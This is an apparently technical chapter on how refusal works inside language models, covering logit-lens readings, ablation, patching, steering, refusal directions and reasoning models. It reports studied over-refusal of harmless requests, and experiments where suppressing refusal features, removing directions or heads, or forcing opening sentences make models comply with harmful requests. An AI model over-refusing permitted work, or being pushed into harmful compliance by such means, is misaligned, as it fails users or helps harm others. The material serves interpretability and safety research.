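Mosafer calls the judo reading a trace of over-caution, the tendency to treat a harmless request as harmful because it contains alarming words. This interpretation is plausible, since the difference between the chat model and the raw model suggests that the apology comes from later training, and "choking" is the kind of word that could set it off. But a model can show over-caution internally and still answer the request, and Mosafer doesn't report what this one replied.

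Whether the model refused the judo question is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Prosvirnin and colleagues, who found that the same chat model refused 14.7 percent (about 47) of their 320 harmless prompts, most of which came from XSTest. At that rate, the model would probably have answered the judo question. However, Mosafer picked this question because it had the most safety words of all the harmless prompts, so if safety words predict refusal, the model was more likely to refuse it than the average harmless prompt.

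The J-lens can't settle this question, because its readings aren't predictions of the next word. The choice of example also makes the reading look more typical than it is. With 250 harmless questions to choose from, even a model that is rarely over-cautious may have one where "Sorry" ranks near the top. The share of all harmless questions on which refusal words rank that high would be more useful than a single example.

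Since the model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the missing test. It involves generating one reply to the judo question with greedy decoding and perhaps 20 with sampling, labelling each full reply, and doing the same for harmless questions that show few or no refusal words in the lens. If the model refuses the judo question more often, refusal words in the lens are a useful warning of over-refusal. If it answers both kinds of question equally often, "Sorry" at layer 36 is a sign of caution that later layers usually override.

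## Testing whether the scores reflect a cause of refusal

If the logit lens ranks "sorry" first at layer 22, this shows where the refusal becomes visible as a word, but not what causes it. Finding the cause requires intervening inside the model.

### Why the cause may lie in another layer

An invented model with 30 layers illustrates the problem. Its residual stream at the decision point holds two numbers. The first, $h$, starts at 0, and layer 5 sets it to 1 if the request is for something fake or harmful. The second, $r$, is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Here". $r$ starts at −1, and layer 20 adds $4h$ to it. The unembedding uses only $r$.

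For the café owner's fake review, the logit lens gives −1 up to layer 19 and 3 from layer 20 onward, so "I" first leads at layer 20. But whether the model would refuse already depended on what layer 5 wrote. The lens can't show this because $h$ has no effect on the unembedding's output. Real models seem to contain something like $h$, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal lie along different directions.

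A tuned lens could learn that $h$ predicts "I" and show "I" from layer 5 onward. That would be a better forecast, but the score at layer 5 would still only reflect information about the request. The lens would give the same reading if the later layers didn't use $h$ and the refusal came from another signal that usually occurs with it.

Later layers can also reverse a lead that the lens shows at earlier layers. Suppose layer 25 subtracts 5 from $r$ whenever the user tells the model to begin its reply with "Here is". The lens then shows "I" in the lead from layer 20 to layer 24, but $r$ ends at −2 and the reply begins with "Here".

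### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes or replaces what a component adds. In the invented model, removing layer 5's contribution leaves $h$ at 0 and $r$ at −1, so the reply begins with "Here". Removing layer 20's contribution does the same. Both layers are part of one causal chain, so there may be no single layer where the model "decides".

The result also depends on what replaces a component's output. Setting the output to zero can put the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, which alone may change the response. Replacing the output with its average over ordinary prompts usually disturbs the model less.

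Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. In the café example, a researcher could pair the request for a fake review with a similar request for an honest description of the café. The researcher saves what layer 5 writes during the fake-review run and inserts it into the honest-description run. If the model now refuses to write the description, the copied state is enough to cause a refusal in that setting. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original refusal depended on that state. The two requests should be as similar as possible because the copied state carries every difference between them, not just the one under study.

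Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. Adding 1 to $h$ on a harmless request would make the invented model refuse it. Steering shows what a model can be made to do, which may differ from what it ordinarily does. Steering too strongly can also make the output incoherent. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that, in Gemma-2-9B-IT, one strength that left the output coherent at layer 20 made all of it degenerate at layer 31. A refusal score could fall in such a run only because the model no longer writes sentences.

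Ablation can miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose layer 21 of the invented model adds $4h$ whenever $r$ is still below zero. Removing layer 20's contribution then doesn't change the reply, even though layer 20 alone produces the refusal in an ordinary run. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of redundancy in two chat models. Some features involved in refusal stayed inactive until others were suppressed, while suppressing equal numbers of random features had almost no effect. If ablating a component has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the component plays no part.

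### Predictions and controls

A causal test should start with a prediction that specifies the component, the token position and the expected change. For example, one might predict that copying the attention outputs of certain layers from a harmful request into a harmless one will raise the refusal score and produce more refusals, and that copying them from the harmless request into the harmful one will reduce both.

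Researchers who test many components without a prediction can easily find false effects. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads. If a researcher tests each one and accepts any result that would occur by chance at most 5 percent of the time, about 51 heads will pass even if none of them affects refusal. Researchers can address this by selecting components on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

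The next step is to repeat the intervention on random components of the same kind, in the same number and at about the same depth, and compare the effects. The number matters because removing more of a model does more damage. Depth matters because a late layer writes almost directly to the output, while an early layer's contribution passes through all the later layers. For steering, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same length. Several random draws are better than one because a single draw may happen to include an important component.

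Even a well-matched control may not rule out the simplest explanation, as with the heads that favour answer letters in the multiple-choice experiment.

The last step is to let the model finish its responses and label each one as a refusal or an answer. In published experiments, interventions have moved the refusal score without turning any refusals into answers, and have changed the wording of refusals without changing how many there were.

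### From attention to the MLP layers

Weng and colleagues carried out most of these steps in their study of how a model gets from recognising harm to writing a refusal. Their refusal score compares a list of refusal tokens $\mathcal{R}$ with a list of compliance tokens $\mathcal{C}$, using the logit lens on any residual-stream vector $x$:

$$S(x)=\log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}}e^{z_t(x)}-\log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{C}}e^{z_t(x)}$$

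Here $z_t(x)$ is the logit that the lens gives token $t$. The contribution of an attention or MLP step is the score just after it minus the score just before. The team subtracted the average contribution on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones to isolate the response to harm. If an MLP step raises the score by 2 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones, the difference is 1.5.

They applied this to 18 pairs of raw and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In all 18 chat models, the MLP steps together contributed more to refusal words than the attention steps did. However, in all 36 models, simple classifiers distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones more accurately when they used attention outputs rather than MLP outputs, and the gap was widest in the early layers.

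Chat training raised the MLP contribution in every pair but did not consistently make harmful prompts easier to detect. This suggests that raw models already represent harm and that training mainly teaches them to turn that representation into refusal words.

The contributions partly cancel. In the chat models, for every unit that some MLP steps added towards refusal, others took away about 0.32. The attention steps took away 1.20 for every unit they added. We can therefore infer little from a large contribution at one layer alone, because the next layer may reverse it.

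The measurements so far would look the same if the harm signal in the attention outputs had no influence on the MLP steps. To test this, Weng and colleagues used 100 pairs of matched harmful and harmless prompts. They copied the outputs of a group of attention layers from one prompt's run into the other's, at the last position before the reply. They then repeated the copying while holding a group of later MLP layers at the outputs they produced in the unmodified run. If the attention outputs affect refusal through those MLP layers, holding the layers fixed should block much of the change caused by the copying.

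$$\underbrace{S_{\text{patched}}-S_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{S_{\text{patched}}-S_{\text{restored}}}_{\text{blocked}}+\underbrace{S_{\text{restored}}-S_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{remaining}}$$

If the score is −4 in the unmodified run, 2 after the copying and −2 with the MLP outputs restored, the total effect is 6 and restoring the MLP outputs blocks 4 of it, or two thirds.

The team also generated full responses in all three conditions and had a judge model label them. The table gives the results for models that answer without reasoning first. Each group of three numbers covers the unmodified run, the run with copied attention outputs, and the run with the MLP outputs restored as well.

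| Model | Score change blocked, harmful into harmless | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts | Score change blocked, harmless into harmful | Answers to 100 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 11 → 24 → 14 | No clear change to block | 8 → 10 → 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 11 → 39 → 14 | 69% | 7 → 16 → 11 |
| Gemma4-12B | 82% | 14 → 58 → 16 | 87% | 4 → 22 → 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 29 → 29 → 31 | 11% | 2 → 2 → 3 |

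Gemma4-12B fits the prediction best. Copying attention outputs from harmful prompts quadrupled its refusals of harmless ones, and restoring the MLP outputs removed nearly all of the increase. In Qwen3.5-9B, the copying measurably changed the refusal score, but the number of refusals stayed at 29. A test that measured only the score would have shown an apparent causal effect on refusal in that model too.

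Turning refusals into answers was harder than the reverse. In Llama, the answers to harmful prompts rose only from 8 to 10. One possible reason is that the team changed a single token position, so the later attention layers could still collect information about the harmful request from the unchanged user message.

### How specific the pathway is

Weng and colleagues ran two controls on three of these models. In one, they restored attention outputs instead of MLP outputs at the same later layers. They chose the layers using 50 pairs of prompts and tested them on the other 50. Restoring the MLP outputs removed 27 percent of the effect in Llama, 79 percent in Qwen3-8B and 83 percent in Gemma4-12B. Restoring the attention outputs removed 19 percent of the effect in Gemma and increased it in the other two.

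This comparison favours the MLP layers for a reason that has little to do with refusal. An MLP step processes only the vector at its own position, which the copying had altered. An attention step also draws on earlier positions, which the copying had not altered, so its output may have changed less. If an output barely changed, restoring it can't remove much of the copying's effect.

The other control restored randomly chosen MLP layers, equal in number to the selected ones and located anywhere after the copied attention layers.

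| Model and direction of copying | Blocked by selected MLP layers | Blocked by random later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful into harmless | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful into harmless | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmless into harmful | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma4-12B, harmful into harmless | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma4-12B, harmless into harmful | 87% | 84% |

The selected layers did better every time, but in Gemma the difference was small. The team drew only one random set per model, and that set could overlap with the selected layers. The results support the claim that later MLP layers as a group pass the effect on. They are much weaker evidence that particular layers do so, except perhaps in Qwen3-8B.

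With the four word lists compared earlier, the MLP steps contributed more than the attention steps in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and list. The increase from raw to chat model appeared in all 12, and the last layer made the largest single MLP contribution in 11.

So the measurements mostly hold up when the list of refusal tokens changes. The team recomputed only the contributions with the other lists, so we don't know whether the patching results would hold up too. But the counts of complete responses don't depend on any list, and in Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B they support the same conclusion as the scores.

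### One refusal direction or several

Another line of research looks for a direction in the residual stream instead of a component. Written out, the refusal direction is

$$d=\frac{1}{N_R}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{refused}}x_i-\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{answered}}x_j$$

where $x$ is the internal vector at a fixed layer and position, and $N_R$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of refused and answered requests. In the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied in 2024, weakening this direction made the models refuse less, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests.

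The refusal direction can combine several quantities. At the end of the invented model, $(h, r)$ averages $(1, 3)$ on refused requests and $(0, -1)$ on answered ones, so the refusal direction is the difference, $(1, 4)$. It contains both the information about harm and the preference for "I". An intervention along it changes both, so it can't show which one mattered.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of requests that treat the model as human. It compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

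Yet steering with any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. At the strengths used in the main comparison, the steered Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of harmless ones. Differences between the directions are hard to detect when refusal rates are this high. At lower strengths, the directions for missing information and similar problems took effect somewhat more gradually but followed the same pattern.

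The clearest differences were in wording. Directions based on requests that treat the model as human led to refusals stressing that it is not human. Directions based on incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions led to warnings about harm or illegality.

Each set of prompts has its own average, so eleven sets will give eleven different directions even if one mechanism produces all the refusals. A better test for separate mechanisms is to intervene on one kind of refusal and check whether the others persist. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

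*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports a similar separation between refusals of harmful requests and refusals to reveal the model's own instructions. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an internal vector into a limited number of active features. Suppressing features linked to harmful requests lowered the refusal rate on those requests from 100 to 55 percent and left the rate on questions about the model at 100 percent. Suppressing features linked to questions about the model lowered the rate on those questions from 100 to 35 percent and the rate on harmful requests from 100 to 95 percent. Suppressing random features changed neither rate.

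The drop to 35 percent exaggerates the second effect because it comes from a phrase-based classifier and, as described earlier, most of the lost refusals became deflections. The experiment also used only 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind.

*There Is More to Refusal* also used sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, along with a longer list specific to a style or subject. This would explain how directions can differ and still have similar effects when a researcher strengthens them.

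Several refusal directions can therefore exist without contradicting the claim that changing one direction can change whether a model refuses harmful requests. The newer evidence does conflict with the stronger claim that every kind of refusal depends on a single direction. Redundancy is a separate question, because a direction describes what the model represents, not which component put it there. Several layers can write along the same direction, so removing one layer's contribution may have little effect even when changing the direction itself has a large one.

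### Middle layers or late layers

Researchers also disagree about which layers matter most for refusal. In the chat models that Weng and colleagues studied, the last quarter of the network supplied a median of 64 percent of the MLP steps' positive contributions to refusal words. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, instead point to layers 8 to 11, which lie between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the models they tested.

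Zong and colleagues looked for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that make a model refuse. They took two pairs of models with the same architecture, in which only one model of each pair had safety training. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into its partner and counted refusals on prompts to which the two had originally responded differently.

In the first pair, which was based on Qwen, copying all the MLP weights made the model refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 8 when all the attention weights were copied. It also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights. The MLP layers of such models hold several times as many weights as the attention layers, and the experiment had no control matched for the number of weights, so part of the gap may come from copying more of the model. The MLP weights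 also did better in the second pair, which was based on Llama and tested on smaller sets of 30 prompts.

The evidence for layers 8 to 11 is weaker. In the first pair, Zong and colleagues copied MLP weights four layers at a time. Copying layers 8 to 11 produced the most refusals, 13 out of 100, but copying layers 20 to 23 produced almost as many, 11. In the second pair, no group of four layers produced more than 2 refusals out of 30.

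The paper emphasises that layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches for the best combination of groups, one for each model pair and benchmark. But in one search five groups tied at 3 refusals out of 30, and in another no group produced any refusals. The researchers broke ties by counting safe responses that weren't refusals, so the rankings in those two searches don't reflect refusals.

Copying larger parts of the network gave different results in the two pairs. In the first pair, copying the second half of the network, including attention, produced 44 refusals out of 100, while copying the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, produced 24. In the second pair, on one benchmark, copying the first half produced 18 refusals out of 30, and copying the second half produced none.

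The groups also interact. In the first pair, copying six of the seven MLP groups produced 64 refusals and copying all seven produced 61. That difference could be due to chance, but on one of the smaller benchmarks the count fell from 24 to 19 out of 30. If a group's effect depends on which others are copied with it, it makes little sense to assign each layer a fixed share of the refusal.

Both studies found that MLP layers matter more than attention layers for producing refusals. Their results on depth seem to conflict, but Weng and colleagues measured where refusal words become readable, while Zong and colleagues tested which weights add refusal to a model that lacks it. Raw models already refuse some requests, according to earlier work cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, so their late layers may already be able to put a refusal into words. Copying a middle step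 that connects harm to this ability could then be enough, even though the lens would show the refusal much later.

The same reasoning could explain why transferring attention weights had so little effect. If raw models already detect harm through attention, as Weng and colleagues found, replacing those weights adds little. Neither study tested this explanation. Zong and colleagues note that their method shows where a model stores refusal but not how the model computes it, and they propose activation patching as the next step.

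The late concentration also depends on the prompt format. When Weng and colleagues left out the chat template, the MLP contribution was still larger in all six chat models than in their raw counterparts, but the share from the last quarter of the network was larger in only two.

### When an intervention changes the form of a refusal

An intervention can lower the refusal score without making the model comply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* shows this with 20 harmful prompts to Gemma-2-9B-IT. The researchers suppressed the features linked to harmful requests at three of the model's 42 layers, one layer at a time, and a judge model labelled the complete responses.

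| Condition | Explicit refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 9 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Layer 20 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Layer 31 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Explicit refusals fell by similar amounts at layers 20 and 31. Most of the lost refusals at layer 20 became responses that neither refused nor deflected, while most of those at layer 31 became deflections. Of the 20 responses at layer 31, 15 were still explicit refusals, 3 were deflections and 2 were neither.

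The wording of responses at layer 31 also shifted, from first-person refusals such as "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". The experiment didn't measure first-token scores, but a proxy based on "I" would probably have overstated compliance. If "I" opened every explicit refusal and no other response, its frequency would have fallen from 100 to 75 percent. Treating that drop as compliance would imply that the model answered a quarter of the requests, when at most a tenth of the responses were neither refusals nor deflections.

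Even those two responses may not have done what the user asked. The researchers describe some of the altered outputs as discussions of legality and risk that avoid giving direct harmful help. But some of the effect was probably real compliance. On a scale from 0 to 5, average compliance rose by 0.75 at layer 31, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 1.50.

An intervention can also raise a refusal score when the model was already declining. The researchers steered Gemma at layer 20 with the direction for harmful requests while it answered ten questions about its own instructions. One reply began "As a large language model" without steering and "I cannot fulfill your request" with it. A proxy based on "I" would probably have counted this as a new refusal, although the model hadn't revealed any instructions even without steering.

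Across the ten questions, words and phrases about harm or prohibition rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same strength gave between 1.13 and 2.16, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the rise. The model still declined more than 80 percent of the time. Part of the rise comes from stock phrasing, because the word list included "I cannot provide".

The researchers also made the model refuse harmless requests by strengthening features linked to harmful ones. This worked on 8 of 50 everyday questions, while strengthening random features worked in none of 150 trials. When asked about learning Spanish, the model declined to give instructions and called learning a language "complex and potentially dangerous". Strengthening the features had made the model give a reason for refusing as well as refuse, but a score for "I" would have shown only that the reply began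 like a refusal.

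## Reading models that reason before they answer

In most of the readings so far, the first token the model wrote was also the first token of its answer. A reasoning model first works through the request in a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before it answers the user. If the café owner asks such a model for the fake review, it may begin with "Okay, so the user wants a five-star review" and reach "I can't" 300 tokens later.

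A low score for "I" at the end of the prompt is then uninformative, because neither a refusal nor a review starts there. In *First Token Matters*, "Okay" and "Alright" scored highest whether or not the model later refused. The last layer gave them 55 and 45 percent, and "I" almost nothing. Every later score depends on the reasoning written up to that point, which may differ between runs.

### Where to take the reading

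*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reads models at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to the first token after it. For refusals, we can group the useful positions into five kinds.

| Position | What the model predicts there | What a reading can test |
|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | The first word of the reasoning, often "Okay" | Whether the outcome is predictable before any reasoning |
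| Start of reasoning | The second word | What changes once the first word is in place |
| Sentence boundary | The next sentence of the reasoning | How the outcome changes as the text grows |
| End of reasoning | The marker that closes the reasoning | Whether the conclusion carries over into the answer |
| Start of answer | The first word the user sees | How the answer will open |

The label "first token" could refer to either of the first two positions. In *First Token Matters*, it means the start of reasoning.

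### Does the reasoning change the outcome?

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether a model's refusal depends on the prompt alone or also on which chain of thought the model happens to write. The tests used four open models. Three of them learned to reason by distillation, which means training on text from a larger model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning, including training to reason about safety rules.

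The researchers sampled five reasoning traces at temperature 0.6 for each of 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, then five answers for each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help) without seeing the reasoning. The researchers then compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation of the five scores within each trace.

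| Model | Average score | Spread given only the prompt | Spread given the prompt and one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. But part of this fall would occur even if the reasoning had no effect. Suppose that 24 of a prompt's 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1 by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. Within traces, it is 0.4 for the trace with the answer that scored 1 and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. Shuffling the 25 scores among the five traces and recalculating the average would show how much of the fall comes from grouping the scores.

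Individual prompts give stronger evidence. The researchers sampled ten answers from the DeepSeek Llama model for each of five traces on a request about identity theft. The average scores for the five traces were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation within any trace. This pattern is very unlikely to occur by chance, so the choice of trace determined the outcome for this prompt.

A small spread across traces doesn't show that the prompt determined whether the model would refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model may decide while reasoning and still reach the same conclusion every time.

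### The opening sentence

To find out where in a trace the outcome becomes fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts for which the outcome varied between traces but hardly varied when the same trace was reused. They drew 32 such prompts for each of two models. They gave each model the prompt alone, then the prompt with the first sentence of a trace, then with the first two, and so on, and had it complete each version ten times.

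In the DeepSeek Llama model, the spread of outcomes fell sharply early in the trace, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell more gradually. The difference could come from distillation, which teaches a model to imitate reasoning, but the two models also differ in size.

The researchers then tested opening sentences directly by writing one at the start of the reasoning and having the Llama model continue from it 15 times. They repeated this with the DeepSeek Qwen model, which learned from the same larger model. All the openings in the table start with "Okay, so".

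| Request | Opening continues | Llama score | Qwen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | "someone is asking me how to" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Hoax website | "the user is asking me to create" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hoax website | "I need to create" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Insults for a classmate | "the user is asking for help" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
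| Insults for a classmate | "I need to come up with some comments" | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The published examples cover six prompts and 28 openings. Nine openings describe a person as asking for something, and the Llama model's average score after each of them was 0.07 or lower. After the other 19, the average ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The score seems to depend partly on whether the reasoning starts by treating the request as someone else's or as the model's own task, though 28 examples from specially chosen prompts can't establish a rule.

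These examples also show how a word list can fail inside the reasoning. Every opening after which the Llama model scored above 0.5 on average begins with "Okay, so I". A score that counts "I" as a refusal word would therefore often indicate refusal there when the model goes on to comply. "I" isn't a reliable sign of compliance either, because some openings with the same three words led to refusals.

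### A drop when the reasoning begins

*First Token Matters* locates a safety failure at the very first token. It compares three distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using refusal vectors taken from the chat models. At each token position $t$, the refusal signal is the average projection over all $L$ layers:

$$S_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t}\cdot v_l$$

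where $h_{l,t}$ is the internal vector at layer $l$ and $v_l$ is that layer's refusal vector. The study then measures how much the gap between the chat model's signal and the reasoning model's signal widens from the last prompt token to the first generated token. It divides this change by the average size of the four signals involved. On 100 harmful prompts per pair, the result was 189 percent for the Llama 8B pair, 100 percent for the Qwen 14B pair and only 20 percent for the Qwen 7B pair.

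The results were less consistent on harmless requests, where the signal also dropped around the first token in the 8B reasoning model but stayed comparatively stable in the 7B model. A drop at that position is therefore not specific to harmful requests, and some of the drop in the 8B model may accompany the start of any chain of thought.

The choice of vectors makes this more likely. The study found the attention heads behind the refusal vectors by measuring which heads affected the difference between the logits of "Sure" and "I", so the vectors may respond partly to how a reply opens. At the first generated token, the chat model has usually just written "I" and the reasoning model "Okay", so some gap would appear even if the two were equally likely to refuse. Starting both models with the same word would remove this difference.

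The study shows that the first token affects the outcome. Forcing the reasoning to start with "Safety" reduced the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in the 8B model and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in the 7B model. Adding the refusal vectors at the first token alone reduced it to 7.4 and 15.0 percent. But an intervention that prevents harmful answers doesn't prove that the original drop caused them. Such interventions may also make the model refuse too often. Forcing a full sentence about putting safety first raised the over-refusal score on XSTest from 5.2 to 22.4 percent in the 8B model and from 13.2 to 38.0 percent in the 7B model.

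### A drop when the reasoning ends

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict refusal from the last layer's vector and applied it at every token. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then fell abruptly at the final tokens, which are the fixed template text that closes the reasoning. Models that refused more reliably, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

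Yin and colleagues interpret the high level as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the end. But all the refused examples in their training data were harmful requests and all the answered ones were harmless, so the classifier could have learned to detect harm as well as refusal. They also trained it only on the final token of each sequence, which makes its output in the middle of a trace less reliable. The high level may instead mean that the model still represents the request as harmful, and the drop may be where the classifier begins to reflect the coming answer.

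The end of the trace seems to matter, though. Yin and colleagues attributed the drop to a small set of attention heads, and removing 3 percent of the heads reduced the share of harmful responses to below 10 percent. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent.

### Do the findings agree?

Both studies found that a model can carry signs of harm or refusal and still comply. They found that the signal drops in different places, even though both examined the distilled DeepSeek models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured different things. One compared a reasoning model with a chat model across all layers, and the other used a classifier on the last layer. Running both measures on the same traces would show whether there are two drops or one comes from the method.

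*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) measured how well internal vectors separate reasoning traces that end in refusal from those that end in compliance. In four open models, the separation was wide at the first reasoning token, narrow through the middle and wide again at the end. A classifier given the vector at the first token predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while one given only the token itself did little better than chance. The information in the vector that predicted the outcome appeared in the last part of the prompt, before the reasoning began.

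The average refusal signal can fall without the model losing the information that distinguishes refusal from compliance. Suppose that before the first token the signal averages 3 on traces that will refuse and 1 on traces that will comply, and that afterwards it averages 1 and −1. Both averages have dropped by 2, but the gap between them is unchanged.

Early predictability is also compatible with the effect of opening sentences. Most prompts in a large test set lead to the same outcome nearly every time, and a reading taken before the reasoning can predict those outcomes well. For the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, the same reading can at best indicate that the outcome is uncertain, because the model hasn't yet written the sentence that settles it.

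Esakkiraja and colleagues saw a similar curve for a different choice, whether to call an external tool such as a calculator. The choice was already predictable before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Predictability dipped early, about 5 percent of the way into the trace, and was almost perfect at the end. The pattern may therefore be a general feature of models that reason before a yes-or-no choice.

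However, signals from different positions aren't interchangeable. Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated one refusal direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning tokens. The two generally weren't very similar. They then removed each direction separately and tested the four models on 24 prompts that all of them normally refuse. In the DeepSeek Llama model, removing the reasoning direction raised the average score to 0.89, while removing the prompt direction raised it only to 0.29. In the other three models, removing the prompt direction had the slightly larger effect.

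### Continuing each trace several times

To check a refusal score at any point in the reasoning, a researcher can sample what follows from there:

1. Keep the prompt, system prompt, template and temperature fixed, and sample several complete traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues used five per prompt.
2. Cut each trace after every sentence, or at fixed fractions of its length.
3. At each cut, insert the text that normally closes the reasoning and read the refusal score at the start of the answer.
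4. Return to the cut without that text, have the model finish its reasoning and answer at least ten times, and label each answer.
5. Compare the scores with the shares of answers that refuse, over many traces and prompts.

The third step is necessary because the next token at a sentence boundary usually continues the reasoning. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) takes similar readings on multiple-choice questions, calculating the probability of each answer option after every sentence.

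Here is what one trace might look like for the café owner's request, with invented numbers.

| Last sentence before the cut | Refusal score if the model answers now | Refusals in 20 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.30 | 9 |
| "Okay, so the user is asking for a review of their café." | 0.45 | 14 |
| "They want it to look as if a customer wrote it." | 0.70 | 19 |
| "That would mislead readers, so I should decline." | 0.98 | 20 |

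After the second sentence, the score is 0.70 but 95 percent of the continuations refuse. The score describes an answer given immediately, while the continuations include further reasoning, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the score is wrong. To test the score, the researcher also has to sample answers with the closing text in place. The two conditions can differ considerably, as Yin and colleagues found when they cut reasoning short.

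The continuations also show how much of the uncertainty depends on the trace. If $q_m$ is the share of refusals after prefix $m$, and $\bar q$ is the average over $M$ prefixes of the same prompt, then

$$\bar q(1-\bar q)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}q_m(1-q_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(q_m-\bar q)^2$$

The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is the variance that remains after fixing the prefix, and the second is the variance between prefixes. For the identity-theft request, the refusal shares after the five complete traces were 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the total variance is 0.24, all of it between traces.

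Ri and colleagues multiplied the first term by four, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. They sampled eight traces per prompt and eight final answers from each prefix. With the first 20 percent of a trace, the value was already below 0.2 in every model, compared with 0.875 if each answer were a coin flip. Later reasoning therefore rarely changed the outcome. The second term is needed to tell whether the first fifth of the reasoning had settled the outcome or the prompt had already done so.

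Sampling continuations also helps test whether an apparent turning point in the reasoning changes the outcome. Traces often change direction, for example when a sentence leans towards refusal after several that lean towards helping. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers before and after each such change. In about 74 percent of cases, at least 95 percent of the answers sampled before the change already had the same outcome. A sentence such as "But wait, this might mislead readers" may therefore look like a turning point without being one.

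Deleting a sentence may not show its effect, because the model may write the same idea again. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures this by resampling from the sentence's position, finding the new sentence closest in meaning, and resampling again from there until nothing similar appears. If the model keeps returning to the point about misleading readers in the café trace, deleting that point once won't show what would happen without it.

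### When the answer repeats the reasoning

A high score for "I" at the first answer token may only show that the model is following its written conclusion. In the café table, the score is 0.98 after "I should decline". The score may predict the answer very well, but anyone who read that sentence could make the same prediction without a lens.

To test this, a researcher can edit only the conclusion of the trace. If changing "I should decline" to "I should write it" lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.05, the score depends mainly on that sentence. A researcher can also train a classifier on the text of the reasoning and check whether adding the internal vector improves its predictions. Ri and colleagues made a similar comparison at the first reasoning token and found the vector far more informative than the word. At the start of the answer, the text might predict nearly as well as the vector.

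A logit lens reading at the start of the answer is most useful when it conflicts with the written reasoning. If the reasoning describes the request as harmful and ends with a plan to decline, but "Here" scores highest at the start of the answer, something has changed between the plan and the answer. Such cases would be stronger evidence of the late drop that Yin and colleagues describe than an average over all harmful prompts.

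### Turning the reasoning off

Some models can skip the reasoning, so that the first answer token comes right after the prompt. Qwen3, for example, does this with an empty reasoning block. The logit lens reading is then simpler, but it describes a model answering without the text it would otherwise have written. In the first row of the café table, which covers this case, the score is 0.30, although 9 of 20 normal runs end in refusal.

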